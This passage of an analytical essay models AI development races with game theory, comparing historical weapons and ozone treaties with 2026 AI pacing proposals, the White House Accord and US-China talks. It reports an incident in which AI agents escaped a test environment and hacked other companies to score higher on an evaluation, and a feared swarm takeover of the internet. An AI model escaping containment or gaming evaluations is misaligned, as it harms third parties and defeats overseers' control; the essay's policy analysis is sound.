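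The choice of player can also rule out a settlement. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis, and none ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw. If a treaty failed with such players, the modeller couldn't tell whether the terms or the players caused the failure. No published simulation seems to combine a prize that a player keeps for itself, a disaster that harms every player, and a treaty that the players write themselves and can break.

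### A checking procedure

1. **Test the game engine.** Run it with fixed moves and compare the results with a calculation by hand. The six-round race worked out earlier would do: player A should finish with 109.4 points and a 30% chance of losing them.

2. **Test comprehension in the models that will play.** Ask about the rules, the current position, the effect of a move and expected payoffs, and set a pass mark beforehand. Then include a situation in which one choice can't help anyone, such as paying to avoid a disaster that has no chance of happening.

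3. **Vary the wording.** Use several stories, reverse the order and labels of the choices, and run every combination. State the player's goal in some versions. If calculations help a model pass the comprehension test, treat their presence during play as a separate version, since they may change its choices.

4. **Analyse whole sequences of play.** Record the opening move, the response to a rival's move, behaviour when ahead or behind, and any change near the end. Count each game as one observation, as in experiments with people. If the program can't read a reply and substitutes a move, set that game aside.

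5. **Compare with human data.** Start with a version that people have already played, and compare the range of behaviour as well as the average. Agreement there gives some support for using the model in a similar game, but much less for one with new rules.

### Where these simulations already help

Simulated players are useful for finding faults in an experiment before people take part. The experiment proposed earlier on agreements needs 800 participants. Running a few hundred games between language models first could expose unclear instructions or a way to collect the prize without facing the risk. Modellers can also use simulated players to narrow a long list of treaty designs to a few worth testing on people, provided the ranking holds when the language model or the wording changes.

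Language models can also search for loopholes in a treaty. If a model finds a way to satisfy the treaty's text while still racing, the loophole exists whether or not the model behaves like a government. A failed search is weaker evidence that the treaty has no loopholes, since a determined state might look harder.

Experiments with language models give the most direct evidence when language models will also be the players in the real situation. For example, if companies let AI agents negotiate over shared computing power, the relevant behaviour is how those agents keep promises. The modeller should then test the same models and instructions the companies intend to use, in mixed groups, and repeat the tests whenever the models or instructions change.

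## Comparing the model with real bans and pledges

Participants in simulations and paid experiments don't risk losing a country or company. To see how developers behave when that risk is real, a modeller has to look at governments that banned or limited a dangerous technology. Hindsight makes these cases difficult to interpret, because anyone who knows that a treaty failed can find a large prize or weak inspections that seem to explain the failure.

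### Recording a case before looking at the outcome

The remedy is to pick a cut-off date, such as the day the parties signed, and use only documents written before it. The modeller uses these to record the prize, the shared hazard, the number of developers, the visibility of cheating and the penalties, then writes down the model's predictions before looking up what happened. The modeller needs to measure both whether the parties kept their promises and whether they did anything they would not have done anyway.

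The table applies this record to four treaties on three technologies.

| | Biological weapons, 1972 | Ozone-destroying chemicals, 1987 | Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | All nuclear tests, 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | small for a nuclear power | small, no lasting lead | large, but mostly available underground | small for experienced testers, large for newcomers |
| Shared hazard | epidemics that spread to the user | severe, for everyone | fallout | more states with better weapons |
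| Developers | few | few producers, many users | four, with China close behind | five, and several more able to test |
| Visibility of cheating | very low | high for trade, slower for emissions | high | high, except for very small blasts |
| Penalties | a complaint to the UN Security Council | loss of trade with members | others resume testing | others resume testing, possible collective measures |

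Some of these entries would have been harder to fill in at the time. In 1987 nobody knew how cheap the substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals would become, so a coder who knows this now will tend to rate the prize in that case as small. A modeller can reduce this problem by having two people code each case separately and reporting where they disagree.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

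Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise under Article I never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no inspection system. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council under Article VI, but the Soviet Union could veto any Council action against itself.

A mixed-motive model predicts that any state that wants the weapons will cheat on such a treaty. In the earlier compliance example, complying forever was worth 30. If a developer faces no penalty when inspectors catch it, cheating once is worth 5 + 0.9 × 30, or 32, so the developer does better by cheating even if inspectors are certain to notice.

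The Soviet Union cheated soon after signing. Its leaders expanded their weapons work and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and many foreign scientists thought this plausible. Convincing proof came only in 1989, when the Biopreparat scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. If the chance of exposure were about 6% a year, a secret like this would last about 16 years on average.

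Even then, the American and British governments at first confronted Soviet leaders in private, partly because they did not want to damage relations with a reforming government. This fits the treaty models in which punishing a cheater also hurts the punishers.

The model explains less well why it was the Soviet Union that cheated. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. President Nixon said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". A country with a large nuclear arsenal also had little to gain from a cheap weapon that poorer rivals could copy. But the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal too, and it could not deter anyone with weapons it kept secret.

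Mistaken beliefs may partly explain why the Soviet Union continued its biological weapons programme after Nixon renounced the American one. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon. Soviet ministries and institutes also probably gained money and status from the programme, whether or not it made the country safer. A modeller can fairly easily give a country false beliefs about its rival, but a model with a single payoff for each country can't represent the ministries' separate interests.

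Most other members seem to have kept the ban, although they could have cheated just as safely. Their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them, since most had probably never wanted the weapons.

### Why the ozone treaty was an easier case

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. They later agreed to phase out CFCs. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the American cost of the original cuts at about $21 billion. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports that the agency estimated the benefit to the United States at about $3.6 trillion if other countries took part and $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. On those numbers, the United States should have cut its use whatever other countries did, so it faced a harmony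 game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

The treaty's rules mattered more for countries with less to gain. Article 4 required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members. Article 16 kept the treaty from taking effect until at least 11 countries, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. This threshold eased the tipping problem described earlier, in which trade sanctions make joining worthwhile only once enough other countries have joined.

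Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and CFC production fell almost to zero. A mixed-motive model predicts this, but a purely cooperative one would too, because no country could gain a lasting lead by making the most CFCs. The success also does not prove that the trade restrictions worked. Members rarely had to apply them, which could mean either that the threat was effective or that no country needed to be threatened.

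Cheating still happened. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The six-year delay in detection was tolerable because the cheaters gained only a cheaper way of making insulating foam. A developer that made six years of secret progress on a decisive technology might have no rival left that could punish it.

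### Three attempts to stop nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated, without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and carried out dozens of tests within weeks. The Americans needed until the following spring to resume testing in the atmosphere. The model would predict this collapse when the prize is large and a party can secretly prepare to leave, although the restraint had been weakening since 1959, when President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume.

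The 1963 treaty lasted because the parties limited its ban to tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. The model explains this bargain well. The chance of detection was high for every kind of test the treaty banned, and a state that complied gave up little because it could still test underground.

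France and China never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. The superpowers exploded more than a thousand further devices underground, so the treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. A limit on AI that covered only the largest and most visible training runs could have a similar result if developers moved their work to smaller sites.

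The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only if 44 named states ratify it. In the experiment proposed earlier, all four players had the same payoffs, and requiring everyone to sign made signing the best choice because one refusal would start a race. Real states value a treaty differently, so such a rule lets the one that likes it least block it. Even if each of the 44 states were 95% likely to ratify and decided independently, the chance that all would ratify is only about 10%. The treaty has never taken effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, three years after President Clinton signed it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

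From the middle of 1998 to the end of 2025, North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device. Repeated play could explain this, because the established nuclear powers had already learned most of what they could from tests, and a new test would have invited less experienced rivals to catch up. Pakistan tested less than three weeks after India in 1998, which suggests that restraint sometimes depended on a rival's restraint. But a modeller who predicted in 1996 that testing would continue without a treaty in force would have been mostly wrong.

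### The same record for AI in 2026

| Feature | AI at the end of 2026 | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | very large, and perhaps permanent | none |
| Shared hazard | possibly extinction, with wide disagreement about the odds | none |
| Developers | a few American companies, and Chinese ones close behind | nuclear tests |
| Visibility of cheating | high for released systems, low for internal work | biological weapons |
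| Penalties | none for moving too fast | biological weapons |

This is a worse starting position than any of the four treaties had. Given this record, the model predicts that developers will publicly support restraint and take precautions that put them only slightly behind their competitors, but will not slow down for long.

The commercial part of the prize is also short-lived, which makes delay more expensive. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), said that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay cuts into that period. Ball was writing about delays to release, but a company that slowed its training while others continued would lose the same income.

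### What the employees and Amodei proposed

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on an evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training and the industry might have to pace development.

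A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI research. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and by 2 August Willison (2026) was quoting 1,324. Senior executives also signed, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for an immediate one, because competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

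That pressure exists in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so the statement does not show which game the companies are playing. In a stag hunt, the statement could help by making each company more confident that the others would pause. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped it would establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents in the OpenAI incident had acted like a fanatical group. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought proposals for a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but an extra year or two would now be very useful.

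His plan has three steps, with different conditions:

| Step | What it needs | What it changes in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's | nothing for Anthropic, which committed to it alone | visibility of cheating |
| Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | industry-wide agreement and government help with legal obstacles | speed, for those companies |
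| Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments | a way to verify compliance | speed, for everyone |

Anthropic committed on its own only to permanent evaluators, which do not slow its development. A model with sincere developers predicts that evaluators would come before pacing, because they shorten the time a rival could race in secret and so make pacing easier to sustain. But a company that wanted credit for caution without slowing down would also start with evaluators.

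Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". That condition makes the plan easier for American companies to accept but harder for China, which would be agreeing to stay behind. In the pact Stafford and Trager modelled, the leader had to share other discoveries to keep the laggard from racing.

### Whether pacing protects the companies already ahead

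Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that this caused suspicion that the largest laboratories could end up writing the safety rules, and that they can absorb compliance costs that would burden smaller competitors. A group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass safety laws without shielding the leading companies from competition.

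The charge is plausible, but the companies' support for pacing can't confirm it. In Gan's model, every developer does better under a common rule than in the race, so developers that cared only about the danger to their own business would also favour the rule. The chemical company DuPont was well placed to sell substitutes for CFCs when it began to support international limits on them, but CFCs really were destroying the ozone layer.

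The details of a proposed rule would be better evidence. A limit on development speed that applies only to the largest developers mainly restrains the incumbents, while expensive licences for everyone would mainly restrain their challengers. A modeller can test this by adding an entrant with little money and comparing how each rule changes the entrant's chance of winning and the shared hazard. If a rule greatly reduces the entrant's chance but hardly changes the hazard, the critics are probably right about that rule.

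### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The list does not include Microsoft, Amazon or any foreign company.

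Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems
- an internal team to check that these controls work and to fix problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the results

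The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed, but it leaves open the possibility of turning its four layers into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as industry self-regulation. Basu also reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

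The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, took part in its place. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | hire an external auditor |
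| 31 December 2026 | announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The commitments remain voluntary, and there is no date by which the auditors must finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement as saying only that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet. All five deadlines concern visibility, so a company could meet every one of them while building faster than before.

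### Gan's prediction and how to test it

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts that the accord will not slow the race. Each developer can still choose how much computing power to put into research, so it gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Making the four layers law would not change this.

Audits could still lower the risk by leading companies to do more safety research. Gan runs the model with larger safety shares imposed on all three developers:

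| Computing power for safety research | Computing power for capability research in the race | Probability of disaster in the race | Probability under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

The developers react to the added safety by racing harder. Gan's formulas imply that if they had stayed at 50%, the largest safety share would have cut the probability from 75% to about 46%, so the faster race cancels about 8 of those 29 points. A fall from 75% to 54% would still be a large benefit, but the accord does not require a company to spend 25%, or any other share, on safety.

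The prediction follows almost directly from the assumption that developers lose nothing when an auditor finds a fault. Real companies might lose customers, insurers or investors after a bad audit, and a board committee could refuse to continue until engineers had fixed the problem. If that happened often, the accord would limit speed even though its terms don't mention speed.

Several findings would therefore count against Gan:

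- an auditor's report leads a company to stop a training run for months while its rivals are level or ahead
- the signatories cut the share of computing power they give to capability research, and keep it down after a rival releases a better model
- the signatories slow down after the first audits, while comparable companies that did not sign keep their pace

Neither more safety staff nor audits completed on time would count as evidence, since Gan accepts that the accord can affect safety work. A short delay is also weak evidence. Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more and OpenAI's September delay could have happened without an accord. In Gan's model, six extra weeks for all three developers would lower the probability of disaster from 75% to about 72%, and six extra weeks for only one would lower it to about 74%.

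The test is hard to run because companies don't publish how they divide their computing power. Outsiders can measure the time between releases, but a chip shortage would also lengthen it. Amodei's embedded evaluators could directly report the share of computing power that goes to research, if companies let them. Gan's model also begins only when AI can fully automate coding, so a slowdown before then would be indirect evidence.

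### What the United States and China have agreed

An agreement among American companies would leave out the rivals Amodei cited in Davos as his reason for not slowing down. The two governments have talked about AI but have put very little in writing.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some joint guardrails were needed, but he did not specify them. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account was that the two countries should always keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always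 take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

Older texts are firmer but narrow. In their written summaries of a November 2024 meeting between Xi and President Biden, both governments affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also endorsed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm but sets no limit on developing it.

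None of this restricts speed, and neither side could easily tell whether the other was keeping a promise of human control. Visibility is therefore recorded as very low, with no penalties. The incident channel may be more useful than the promises. If an accident in one country looked like an attack or a secret advance, a quick explanation could prevent a mistaken build-up like the American missile build-up of the late 1950s.

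### How much four treaties can show

With only four treaties and five features to explain their outcomes, a good fit is easy to get by luck. If a coder tossed a coin to mark each feature of each treaty as favourable or unfavourable, there would be a 28% chance that at least one of the five features matched success or failure in all four cases. The chance rises to 49% if the modeller decides only afterwards which direction counts as favourable. The selection is also biased, because governments signed all four treaties. Bans that nobody could agree on might show a different pattern.

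Domestic politics can matter more than anything else in the record. The Senate's 1999 vote did not result from a change in the prize or in the visibility of cheating. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good, but The Straits Times also notes that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. A model that gives "the United States" a single payoff cannot show whether public opinion or political donations have more influence. The employees' statement suggests that companies are similarly divided. A modeller could split each developer into a leader who chooses the speed and a group that can block an agreement, then check whether the agreement survives when their payoffs differ.

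Leaders' statements about restraint are poor evidence of their payoffs. A leader who wants to win has reason to call for a slowdown if it might restrain rivals, and would use the same words as a leader who sincerely wants one. Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. Altman said that OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This would delay a source of funding, although Basu reports that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

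The AI case has one advantage over the treaties because its outcome is still unknown. A modeller can fill in the record now, date it and publish a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. One prediction that follows from the entries above is that all six companies will have hired auditors by the end of January 2027, but that by the end of 2027 none will have held back a finished system for more than three months because of an audit while a rival was ahead.
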